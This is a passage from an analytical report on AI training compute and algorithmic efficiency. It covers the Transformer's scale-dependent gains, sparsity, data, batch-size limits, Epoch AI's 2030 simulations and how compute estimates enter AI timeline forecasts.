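The improvements also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but Gundlach's team measured only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared an LSTM directly with a modern Transformer. Rough figures from other studies for sparse models, data and tokenizers raise the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

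They therefore tested whether some improvements give larger gains in larger runs. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers, and "retro" Transformers that lacked four later improvements, with up to 29 million parameters. For each type, they fitted a curve to the reducible loss of the best runs:

| Type of model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 / C^0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 / C^0.089 |
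| Modern Transformer | 86.2 / C^0.093 |

The exponents for the two Transformers are close, so the later improvements help about equally at every scale. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly with compute, so its disadvantage keeps growing.

The gain from replacing Kaplan's split between parameters and tokens with Chinchilla's also depends on scale, because the two rules recommend similar models for small runs but different ones for large runs. Gundlach's team calculated this gain from the loss formula rather than measuring it.

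### Why two changes account for 88%

Extending these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023 according to their trend line, gives:

| Change | Gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

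Gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and each change can be given a share of the total on a log scale. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,309, which is 88% of the total gain of 3,360 on that scale (ln(1,309)/ln(3,360)). The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the measured exponents could explain the difference.

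The 3.7 for Chinchilla's split comes from the original Chinchilla formula, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected formula gives about 2.4, which would attribute more of the gain to the Transformer. The total and the 88% would stay the same, because the combined gain from the two changes is set by the LSTM experiments.

The extrapolation is a much bigger source of uncertainty. By the 6ND count, the largest runs in the experiments used about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is for runs roughly 100,000 times as large. If the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is 485 when the difference between the exponents is 25% smaller than measured, and 35,860 when it is 25% larger. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might reduce the LSTM's disadvantage.

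The evidence that the Transformer's gain grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for the exact total. Within the experimental range, the gain rises from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. An earlier study of speech models also found that loss falls faster with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs.

### Two curves and many yearly rates

If the gain depends on scale, a single historical change can produce almost any yearly rate. This table uses the fitted curves for the LSTM and the retro Transformer. The last column spreads the gain evenly over ten years:

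| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 | 1.3× |
| 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 | 1.5× |
| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 | 1.8× |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 2.0× |

The gain grows about 4.5-fold each time compute grows a hundredfold, whereas parallel curves would give the same gain in all four rows. The gain also depends on which model's compute is fixed. Fixing the LSTM's compute at 10^22 FLOP, instead of the Transformer's, gives a gain of about 220 rather than 1,300, because the Transformer run that matches the LSTM is much smaller than 10^22 FLOP.

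Suppose developers adopt the Transformer, never improve it, and increase their compute 4.1-fold per year. Their efficiency gain relative to the LSTM will grow about 59% per year for as long as compute keeps growing, but their gain relative to the previous year's Transformer won't grow at all. Gundlach et al. make the same comparison for sparse Transformers, whose gain grows about 63% per year relative to LSTMs but stays at a factor of 2 relative to dense Transformers.

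A researcher could therefore observe steady progress in methods during years when nobody invented anything useful, but that progress would stop if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply from August 2026, estimates how much this matters, using somewhat higher figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the historical growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold for runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which developers can't do again.

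### Tests of compute-dependent advances

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. They use published results to classify both the Transformer (a 20–50× gain) and mixtures of experts (7–11×) as compute-dependent.

They lacked the resources to test either of these. Instead, they trained small GPT-2-style models for 50,000 steps and tested two attention methods they expected to be compute-dependent. The methods were multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some intermediate results, and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

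| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

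Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the results support their framework because the attention methods hurt the smaller model but hardly affected the larger one. But the supposedly compute-independent gains also changed with size, and their combined gain fell by almost half in a model about twice as large.

The results are also inconsistent. For the larger model, both attention methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, but the reported gains are below 1. The experiments cover only two model sizes, both small, so they are weak evidence about frontier runs. Gundlach's comparison of the LSTM and the Transformer tests scale dependence more directly.

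### What sparsity adds

People discussing scaling often claim that a model with 8-fold sparsity needs a third as much compute as a dense one, and that a model with about 30-fold sparsity needs a sixth. Both figures were read off charts in the appendix of *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which compared models of different sparsity trained with the same compute. The main text reports only that sparser models reached a lower loss at every compute budget tested.

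The sparser models did best with more total parameters, fewer active ones and more training tokens. According to the same reading of the charts, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises by the same factor as the efficiency gain, so sparsity reduces the compute needed but not the data. For example, a compute-optimal dense model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. With a threefold gain, a sparse model would need 4 × 10^23 FLOP and 33 billion active parameters, with 60 tokens per active parameter, which is still 2 trillion tokens.

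Other estimates of the gain vary widely, partly because researchers hold different things constant. As Li, Lo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs*, some comparisons give the dense and mixture-of-experts models the same number of tokens, while others give them the same compute. A comparison can underestimate the gain from sparsity if it uses a ratio of tokens to active parameters that suits only the dense model.

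Gundlach's team reviewed several studies and estimated a gain of at most 2 that doesn't depend on scale. Forethought disagrees, citing estimates of 7 at 10^22 FLOP from one study and 20 at 10^20 FLOP from another. The gain grows with compute in both studies, but their estimates of its size are clearly inconsistent.

Abnar and colleagues' results also suggest that the efficiency gain from sparsity grows with scale. Sparsity reduced the loss by about the same amount at every compute budget they tested. Because loss falls more slowly as compute increases, achieving that reduction without sparsity would take a larger multiple of compute in larger runs.

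However, equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. The sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than dense models with the same loss. Lower utilization also reduces the benefit. The multilingual experiments mentioned earlier used 1.69 times as many GPU-hours per operation, which would turn a threefold saving in FLOP into a 1.8-fold saving in chip time.

### Better data and post-training

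The LSTM experiments don't measure the value of better data, because every model was trained on the same dataset. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Developers have moved from training on barely filtered web pages to training on heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do.

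Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They measured the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

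Patel and Han found that upgrading the recipe and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, which suggests that the compute savings overlap considerably. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but that doesn't mean the compute savings multiply.

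The experiments may also overstate the importance of data for frontier models. Small models have little capacity to spare, so what they train on matters a lot. Large models can also learn from lower-quality text, and filtering too strictly would force developers to repeat the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small runs but hurt runs with enough compute. The experiments may understate the value of other innovations in the newer recipes, which are meant to keep large runs stable and show little benefit in small ones.

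These experiments don't measure the gains from post-training, which include the roughly tenfold reduction in pre-training compute from reasoning techniques mentioned earlier. Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to tell how fast post-training is becoming more efficient. These gains may also depend on scale, since reinforcement learning can only reward successes if the model sometimes succeeds, and a small model may not.

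### Choosing a yearly rate

Epoch AI's survey of the evidence includes two further estimates from 2025, one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The rates below don't all measure the same thing:

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 regression | Compute for the same loss | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× |
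| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, frontier models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | Compute for the same capability | 20× (overall guess; median estimate 16×) | 2–200× (for the overall guess) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | 3.5× (converted) | Not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM to 2023 methods, with growing compute | 2.1× | Not given as a rate |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

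Patel and Han's narrow range covers only one standard deviation of measurement error at one scale. It doesn't include uncertainty about their choice of recipes and datasets, or about larger runs.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 regression and wrote Epoch AI's survey, now estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about tenfold per year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. But tenfold per year would imply a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which Ho finds hard to reconcile with how similar their algorithms are. Better data and scale-dependent improvements could both help explain the discrepancy, but Ho isn't convinced that they fully account for it. Models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which favours data as an explanation because scale-dependent gains alone can't account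 for that improvement.

Threefold per year remains a reasonable central estimate of efficiency growth for frontier pre-training as long as compute keeps growing quickly. It is less suitable for runs of a fixed size, where Forethought's 13-month doubling time implies about 1.9-fold per year. Even that rate depends mostly on the one-time switch to the Transformer. Forecasts that assume slower compute growth but keep efficiency growing threefold per year may therefore be too optimistic. However, larger runs could reveal improvements that look useless at small scale, so past rates at fixed compute don't set a firm upper limit on future rates.

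## Combining the uncertainties under conservative and optimistic assumptions

To predict what future models can do, forecasters have to combine the limits on the size of training runs with the rate at which methods improve, and both are uncertain by large factors. They often respond with "conservative" assumptions, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings.

Whether an assumption is conservative depends on the question. Assuming scarce power, small batches and slow progress in methods is cautious when judging whether a huge training run is feasible, but incautious when judging how soon to prepare for powerful systems. Epoch AI's study of what could limit training runs by 2030 is conservative in the first sense. It "conservatively" assumes that 4-bit training won't be useful and that synthetic data won't add to the supply of training data, and both assumptions make the largest feasible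 run smaller. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) warns about the risk of estimating too low. It forecasts how many models will exceed legal compute thresholds, and points out that a government that underestimates the number may not build enough capacity to enforce its rules.

Below, a conservative assumption lowers the estimate of the largest feasible run or the efficiency gain, and an optimistic one raises it. The terms do not imply that either outcome is safer.

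A conservative batch size protects developers against wasted tokens but makes training take longer. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) took the threshold from Zhang and colleagues, cut it by 20% and rounded down to a power of two. A batch at Zhang's threshold already takes about six times the minimum number of steps, which is fine for small experiments but could rule out a frontier run. The paper measured everything in tokens, which makes Zhang's formula give a threshold about 30% higher than in the units that match the team's own forecasts, so the 20% cut roughly cancelled the difference and only the rounding left any margin.

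### How errors in multiplied factors combine

Most compute estimates multiply several inputs, so their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, the combined error on the logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. This table assumes that each input has a 90% interval from a third to three times its central value:

| Number of inputs | Error if every input is at its extreme | Combined 90% error if independent |
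|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 3× |
| 2 | 9× | 4.7× |
| 4 | 81× | 9× |

Setting all four inputs to their worst values gives an error nine times as large as the evidence supports. The chance that four independent inputs all fall in their top 5% is one in 160,000.

If two inputs each have a 3× error, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the combined error from 4.7× to 6.7×, because they tend to be in the same direction. A correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 3×, the same as for one input alone. When a formula squares an input, that input's error doubles on the logarithmic scale, as happens with batch size in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency limit.

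Limits on the size of a training run combine by taking the smallest, not by multiplying them. If power allows a run of one size and chips allow another, the smaller size is the maximum, and uncertainty about the larger one has little effect. The smallest of several uncertain limits also tends to be lower than any one of them considered alone. For example, if two independent limits have the same median, there is a 75% chance that at least one falls below it.

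### Epoch AI's simulation for 2030

Epoch AI's 2030 study combines four limits in this way. For each input, Epoch AI's researchers chose values for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and fitted a distribution to them. A computer then drew thousands of combinations and calculated the largest run that each limit would allow:

| Limit | Supply for one training run (80% interval) | Largest run in FLOP (80% interval) |
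|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW across several sites | 2 × 10^28 – 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 – 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 – 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Batch size grows with the cube root of model size | 3 × 10^30 – 1 × 10^32 |

Together, the limits on training compute give a median of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. Power is most likely to be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

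The central power estimate starts with 90 GW of capacity in all US data centres by 2030. Other uses take 60 GW, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company gets a third of that and puts 80% of its share, about 8 GW, into one run. For each draw, the simulation works out the largest run across several sites that power would allow and the largest that network bandwidth would allow, then takes the smaller. If a single large campus could support a bigger run, the simulation uses that run instead.

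The combined median equals the midpoint of the power interval on a logarithmic scale. This is a little surprising, because the smallest of four limits should usually be lower than the power limit alone. If the four limits were independent and log-normal, the combined median would be closer to 1 × 10^29. Correlation between power and chips explains part of the gap, and Epoch AI's distributions aren't exactly log-normal.

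Epoch AI assumed several correlations, including 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because a company that invests heavily in one will probably invest in the other. It set −0.7 between run length and improvement in chips, because developers have less reason to cut a run short if better chips are slow to arrive. The published table also gives +0.5 between run length and growth in power, which looks wrong. The stated reason is that developers will train for longer if power is scarce, which implies a negative correlation. A negative correlation would narrow the range of results, whereas a positive one widens it.

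*Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (Nesov, 2026) projects 1 × 10^29 FLOP for 2030, within a factor of two of Epoch AI's median. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two differences in the assumptions nearly cancel. Epoch AI assumed much less total power than Nesov but a much larger share for one training run. Nesov gives the run 7 GW, close to Epoch AI's 8 GW, but that is a quarter of the 28 GW that one company would have at the end of 2029. Epoch AI expected only about 30 GW for all AI data centres in the United States.

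### Scenarios for the number of large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes a different approach and moves several inputs to high or low values at once. It projects the number of notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, costly or historically important. The largest run in each year depends on investment, hardware prices and run length, and the other models follow the historical spread of compute below the largest run. Three inputs differ between the scenarios:

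| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, but disappointing progress stops them from going much further. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers keep up with the leader. In every scenario, hardware prices, run length and the spread of compute each have their own probability distribution.

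Epoch AI checked whether the scenarios were possible as a whole and found that its first versions required too much power in 2030. It therefore lowered the cost of the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario, and from about $300 billion to about $200 billion in the median scenario. Even after the cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 GW for training, while forecasts of power for all AI uses in 2030 centre on about 100 GW. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely. Each of its inputs might be plausible alone, but together they are hard to reconcile with the limits that the 2030 study describes.

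The conservative scenario may already be too low. Epoch AI assumes that each H100 costs $24,000–48,000, including servers and networking. At those prices, the computing capacity of Colossus 2 would cost $36–72 billion, although newer chips provide the same speed for less money.

Kumar and Manning drew their inputs at random instead of setting them to extremes. For annual growth in AI compute, they averaged estimates of 6.3-fold and 3.4-fold from two sources, giving the lower one three times the weight. They then added random variation to the result, about 4.1-fold. They also varied the largest run's share of each year's training compute from 5% to 50%. Their 90% interval for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 is 45 to 148, a 3.3-fold range, with a median of 81. Epoch AI's scenarios already differ eightfold for 2027, from 10 models to 80. Kumar and Manning's range is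 narrower partly because of their method and partly because they used narrower input ranges. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so gaps in it could affect both.

Epoch AI also varied one input at a time and found that the most important input changes as the frontier moves. At first, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many models use nearly as much compute as the largest run. By 2030 this hardly matters, because 10^26 FLOP will be an average run.

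### A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028

The relative importance of batch size and efficiency also depends on scale. For 2028, Nesov projects a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which would train 3.7 trillion active parameters on 900 trillion tokens if data were unlimited. If each step takes four seconds, slightly less than in Epoch AI's plan for 23 sites, three months allow about 2 million steps, so the batch has to be about 450 million tokens.

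The critical batch size takes three values. The low value, 150 million tokens, assumes growth as C^(1/6) from the 9.7 million that the law of Bergsma and colleagues gives for a compute-optimal model with 3.3 billion parameters. The middle value, 780 million, extrapolates their law to 900 trillion training tokens. The high value, 1.6 billion, uses the steepest exponent from their fits, 0.53, beyond 30 billion training tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline of 27 million is too low to include, given the batch sizes developers already use.

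The low value for yearly efficiency gains is 1.6-fold, which Patel and Han measured on public recipes and data. The middle value is the usual threefold, and the high value is the sixfold from combined benchmarks. Over the two years from 2026 to 2028, these compound to 2.6-fold, ninefold and 36-fold.

With B at 450 million, the run uses 1 + B/B_crit times as many tokens as it would with very small batches. Dividing the training compute by that factor and multiplying by the efficiency gain gives effective compute, measured against 2026 methods and small batches:

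| Critical batch size (tokens) | Tokens relative to minimum | Extra tokens | Effective compute at 1.6× per year | At 3× per year | At 6× per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 4.0 | 670 trillion | 1.3 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^29 |
| 780 million | 1.6 | 330 trillion | 3.2 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^29 |
| 1.6 billion | 1.3 | 200 trillion | 4.0 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^29 | 5.6 × 10^29 |

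Effective compute varies about threefold down each column and 14-fold across each row, so the efficiency rate is the more important unknown at this scale. The lowest and highest values in the table differ 43-fold. If the two ranges are independent 90% intervals, however, the combined interval spans only about 18-fold, and efficiency accounts for about 85% of the combined variance on the logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's model-count study cites a narrower range of published rates, 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold per year, which still gives a ninefold range over two years.

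The top row is somewhat too generous. The laws depend on the minimum number of tokens, which is lower than 900 trillion when some are wasted. Correcting for this raises the multiple from 4.0 to 4.8 in the top row and from 1.6 to 1.7 in the middle row. The model is also too large, because it is built for 900 trillion useful tokens but effectively gets a quarter of that or less.

The multiples in the table depend just as much on the assumption of four-second steps as on the critical batch size. Steps four times as fast allow a batch one quarter the size, which reduces waste exactly as much as quadrupling the critical batch size would. With one-second steps, the multiples are only 1.7, 1.15 and 1.07. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* likewise suggests that moderate errors near the best batch size waste little compute. The batch sizes that waste at most 5% of compute cover about a fourfold range.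 The critical batch size matters when meeting a deadline requires a batch far above that range.

Nesov's own figure for effective compute falls near the low end of the table. Nesov expects the 2028 model to have perhaps 20 times the effective compute of the largest 2026 model, or about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP. The factor of 20 combines 15 times the training compute with a twofold gain from greater sparsity, reduced to account for a shortage of data. This estimate leaves out any other improvement in methods, so it should be lower than the middle of the table.

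### The same calculation at 10^30 FLOP

At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 10^30 FLOP would have 26 trillion active parameters and 6,300 trillion tokens. Keeping the three months and the four-second steps gives:

| | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size needed | 450 million | 3.2 billion |
| Critical batch size (low, middle, high) | 150 million, 780 million, 1.6 billion | 290 million, 1.9 billion, 4.4 billion |
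| Tokens relative to minimum | 4.0, 1.6, 1.3 | 12, 2.7, 1.7 |
| Range due to critical batch size | 3.1-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Range due to two years of efficiency gains | 14-fold | 14-fold |

Batch size matters more in the larger run because the batch size needed to meet the deadline grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the critical batch size grows only with about the square root of that number. Uncertainty about the critical batch size is equivalent to about 10 months of uncertainty about efficiency at 2 × 10^28 FLOP and about 18 months at 10^30 FLOP.

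It also affects whether the larger run can meet its goal. To match a small-batch run of 10^30 FLOP with the same methods, the developer needs at least 21 million steps in the low case, 3.3 million in the middle case and 1.4 million in the high case. Only 2 million steps fit in three months, so no number of chips is enough in the low and middle cases unless each step takes less time. At 2 × 10^28 FLOP, only the low case requires more than 2 million steps.

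Efficiency still matters more for what the larger run would achieve, because that run is further away. Nesov projects only 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP for 2031. If a run of 10^30 FLOP took place in 2032, six years of efficiency gains at sixfold per year would be almost 2,800 times as large as six years at 1.6-fold. The range would be about 25-fold if each year's error were independent. But forecasters are mostly unsure of the average rate, and an error in the average repeats every year, so the true uncertainty is probably closer to 2,800-fold.

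### How sparsity changes the batch size

The table treats batch size and efficiency as separate, but some methods, most clearly sparsity, affect both. Nesov uses 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model and 240 tokens per active parameter at 30-fold sparsity, along with a sixfold efficiency gain.

A dense model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP would therefore use about 365 trillion tokens, compared with 900 trillion for the sparse one. By Bergsma's law, the sparse model's extra tokens raise the critical batch size by about 50%. But finishing in the same number of steps takes a batch 2.5 times as large, so the token multiple rises from 1.36 to 1.58. With a fixed budget and deadline, a developer gains 5.2-fold from sparsity instead of sixfold. In the low case, where the critical batch size depends only on compute, the gain falls to 3.3-fold. At equal loss, the gain is still sixfold because the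 dense model would need as many tokens as the sparse one.

Sparsity may also raise the critical batch size directly, which would offset this loss. In *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 1,800 models and found that the optimal batch size rises with both the number of training tokens and sparsity. The increase with sparsity is less than proportional, so experts in sparser models still see fewer tokens per step. Their laws predicted near-optimal settings for a 12-billion-parameter model that activates one in 64 experts. However, they measured the optimal batch size, and the critical batch size may not rise by the same factor.

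Sparsity could raise the critical batch size by less than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) argue in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that very large batches mainly strain the parameters that every token uses, which sparsity does not help. If the critical batch size did grow with the square root of sparsity, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, the middle value for the 2028 run would rise to about 4.3 billion tokens and the waste would fall to about 11%, a more optimistic result than any in the table.

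The need for more tokens also affects Epoch AI's 2030 simulation, which assumes 20 tokens per parameter. At 240 tokens per parameter, the same stock of data supports one twelfth of the training compute, and the data limit falls to between 5 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Data would then be about as likely as power to be the limiting constraint. Epoch AI mentions the problem in a note but leaves it out of the simulation because the scaling of sparse models is poorly understood.

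Developers short of data can train a larger model on fewer tokens. With 200 trillion unique tokens, Nesov's 2028 model would have 7.9 trillion active parameters and train on the data about twice, for a total of about 420 trillion tokens. If repeated tokens behave like new ones, this lowers the middle multiple from 1.6 to 1.4 and makes the deadline easier to meet, although the data shortage hurts the model in other ways.

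This advantage depends on larger models completing each training step as fast as smaller ones. Bergsma and colleagues found the opposite when step time grows with model size. With large batches, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter used less compute and time than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

### Whether efficiency gains survive large batches

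Researchers usually measure efficiency gains in small runs with modest batches. The trade-off formula shows why a gain could shrink in a larger batch. It can be written as:

D = D_min + S_min × B

Suppose a new method halves D_min but leaves S_min unchanged. With very small batches, it needs half as many tokens as the old method. At the old critical batch size, it needs 1.5 times the old D_min, while the old method needs twice the old D_min, so the gain is 1.33-fold. At four times the old critical batch size, the gain falls to 1.11-fold. A method that halves both D_min and S_min keeps its twofold gain at every batch size.

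The yearly efficiency estimates don't distinguish these cases. In the middle of the 2028 table, a ninefold gain might come from training a model a third the size on a third as many tokens. If the token saving left S_min unchanged, a batch of 450 million tokens would reduce that saving from threefold to 1.7-fold, and the total gain to about fivefold.

Experiments with the optimizer Muon give conflicting evidence about which case is more realistic. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), a 320-million-parameter model generally needed less data with Muon than with AdamW, but the gap narrowed at the largest batch sizes. In *Muon*, the gap persisted or grew.

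Khona and colleagues provide the evidence closest to frontier practice, from models of up to 72 billion parameters and datasets of 1 to 3 trillion tokens. AdamW did worse as batches grew, while Muon and another optimizer, SOAP, continued to perform well at batches of up to 100 million tokens. Bergsma's law, fitted to AdamW runs, predicts a critical batch size of only 34 to 56 million tokens for that much data. Muon's gain therefore seems to grow with batch size in large models, and the middle critical batch size in the 2028 table may be too low for developers who use Muon. Gains from better data or new model designs could vary with batch size in a different way.

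Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with more compute have benefited more from new methods, because some gains appear only in large runs. If so, a low critical batch size would reduce both the useful training compute and the efficiency gain. A correlation of 0.5 between the two widens the 18-fold range for the 2028 run to 29-fold. The correlation could instead be negative if methods that save compute tend to need larger batches than developers can use efficiently. A correlation of −0.5 narrows the range to tenfold.

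## How compute estimates enter forecasts of AI timelines

Forecasters use compute estimates in two ways. Some estimate how much compute an ability requires and then when a developer will be able to afford it. Others measure how fast AI is improving, extrapolate the trend, and use compute to judge whether progress will speed up or slow down. The first method depends on an absolute number of FLOP and the second mainly on growth rates, so an error that greatly changes one forecast may barely affect the other.

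### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of the first kind in 2020. It estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods.
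2. Reduce that requirement each year as methods improve.
3. Estimate how many FLOP a dollar will buy each year.
4. Estimate how much a developer will spend on one run. The forecast date is the first year in which this budget buys enough FLOP.

For the first step, Cotra assumed that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s. A person aged 32 has lived about a billion seconds, so learning everything an adult knows corresponds to roughly 10^24 FLOP. At the other extreme, all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution comes to about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra gave these two anchors little weight and relied mostly on anchors between them, which assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. The amount of data depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well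 it did, which could be seconds or years.

Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

For the other steps, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of US GDP. At these rates, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold per year after 2025.

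Ajeya Cotra's draft report gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". Cotra moved the median to 2040 in a 2022 update, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed enough to count as transformative.

### Davidson's research loop

Cotra treated better methods as something that happens at a fixed rate. Tom Davidson's model, published in 2023, lets AI speed up the research that produces them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its equations, which cover the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, labour, effective compute and the level of automation as inputs. The calculation works roughly like this:

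1. Take a requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's central value was about 10^36 FLOP with the methods of the early 2020s.
2. Assume that AI can do 20% of tasks with less effective compute. The central gap was four orders of magnitude, so the first 20% would take 10^32 FLOP.
3. Multiply each year's training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, and read off the share of tasks AI can do.
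4. Combine human researchers, the AIs that developers can afford to run, and the compute available for experiments into a total research effort.
5. Use that effort to raise efficiency, and repeat for the next year.

The fifth step includes diminishing returns. In a simple version, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to research effort divided by the efficiency already achieved. If effort doubles, efficiency at first improves twice as fast, but the rate falls back to its original level by the time efficiency has doubled. Only another increase in effort can then raise the rate again.

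Compute therefore appears in four places: the requirement, the training run, the AIs that do the research, and the experiments. With Davidson's settings, AI reaches the final requirement around 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

### Extrapolating measured ability

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a trend in test results instead of a comparison with the brain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The forecasters choose a time horizon that they think would let AI replace all of a company's programmers, then extrapolate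 the trend to estimate how much effective compute a model with that horizon would need.

The AI Futures Project uses this requirement in a simulation with three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments ("research taste"), and finally improves itself without human help. Training compute raises effective compute directly, while experiment compute limits how fast research can raise software efficiency, because even unlimited programmers have to wait for their experiments to run.

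The simulation from December 2025 put superhuman coding about five years later than the group's model from that April, when both used one forecaster's median settings:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from partly automated research | 2 years |
| New values for the time-horizon trend and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
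| Experiment compute as a separate input | 1 year |

Compute accounts for at most two of the five years. The largest change came from how the forecasters modelled AI's contribution to research.

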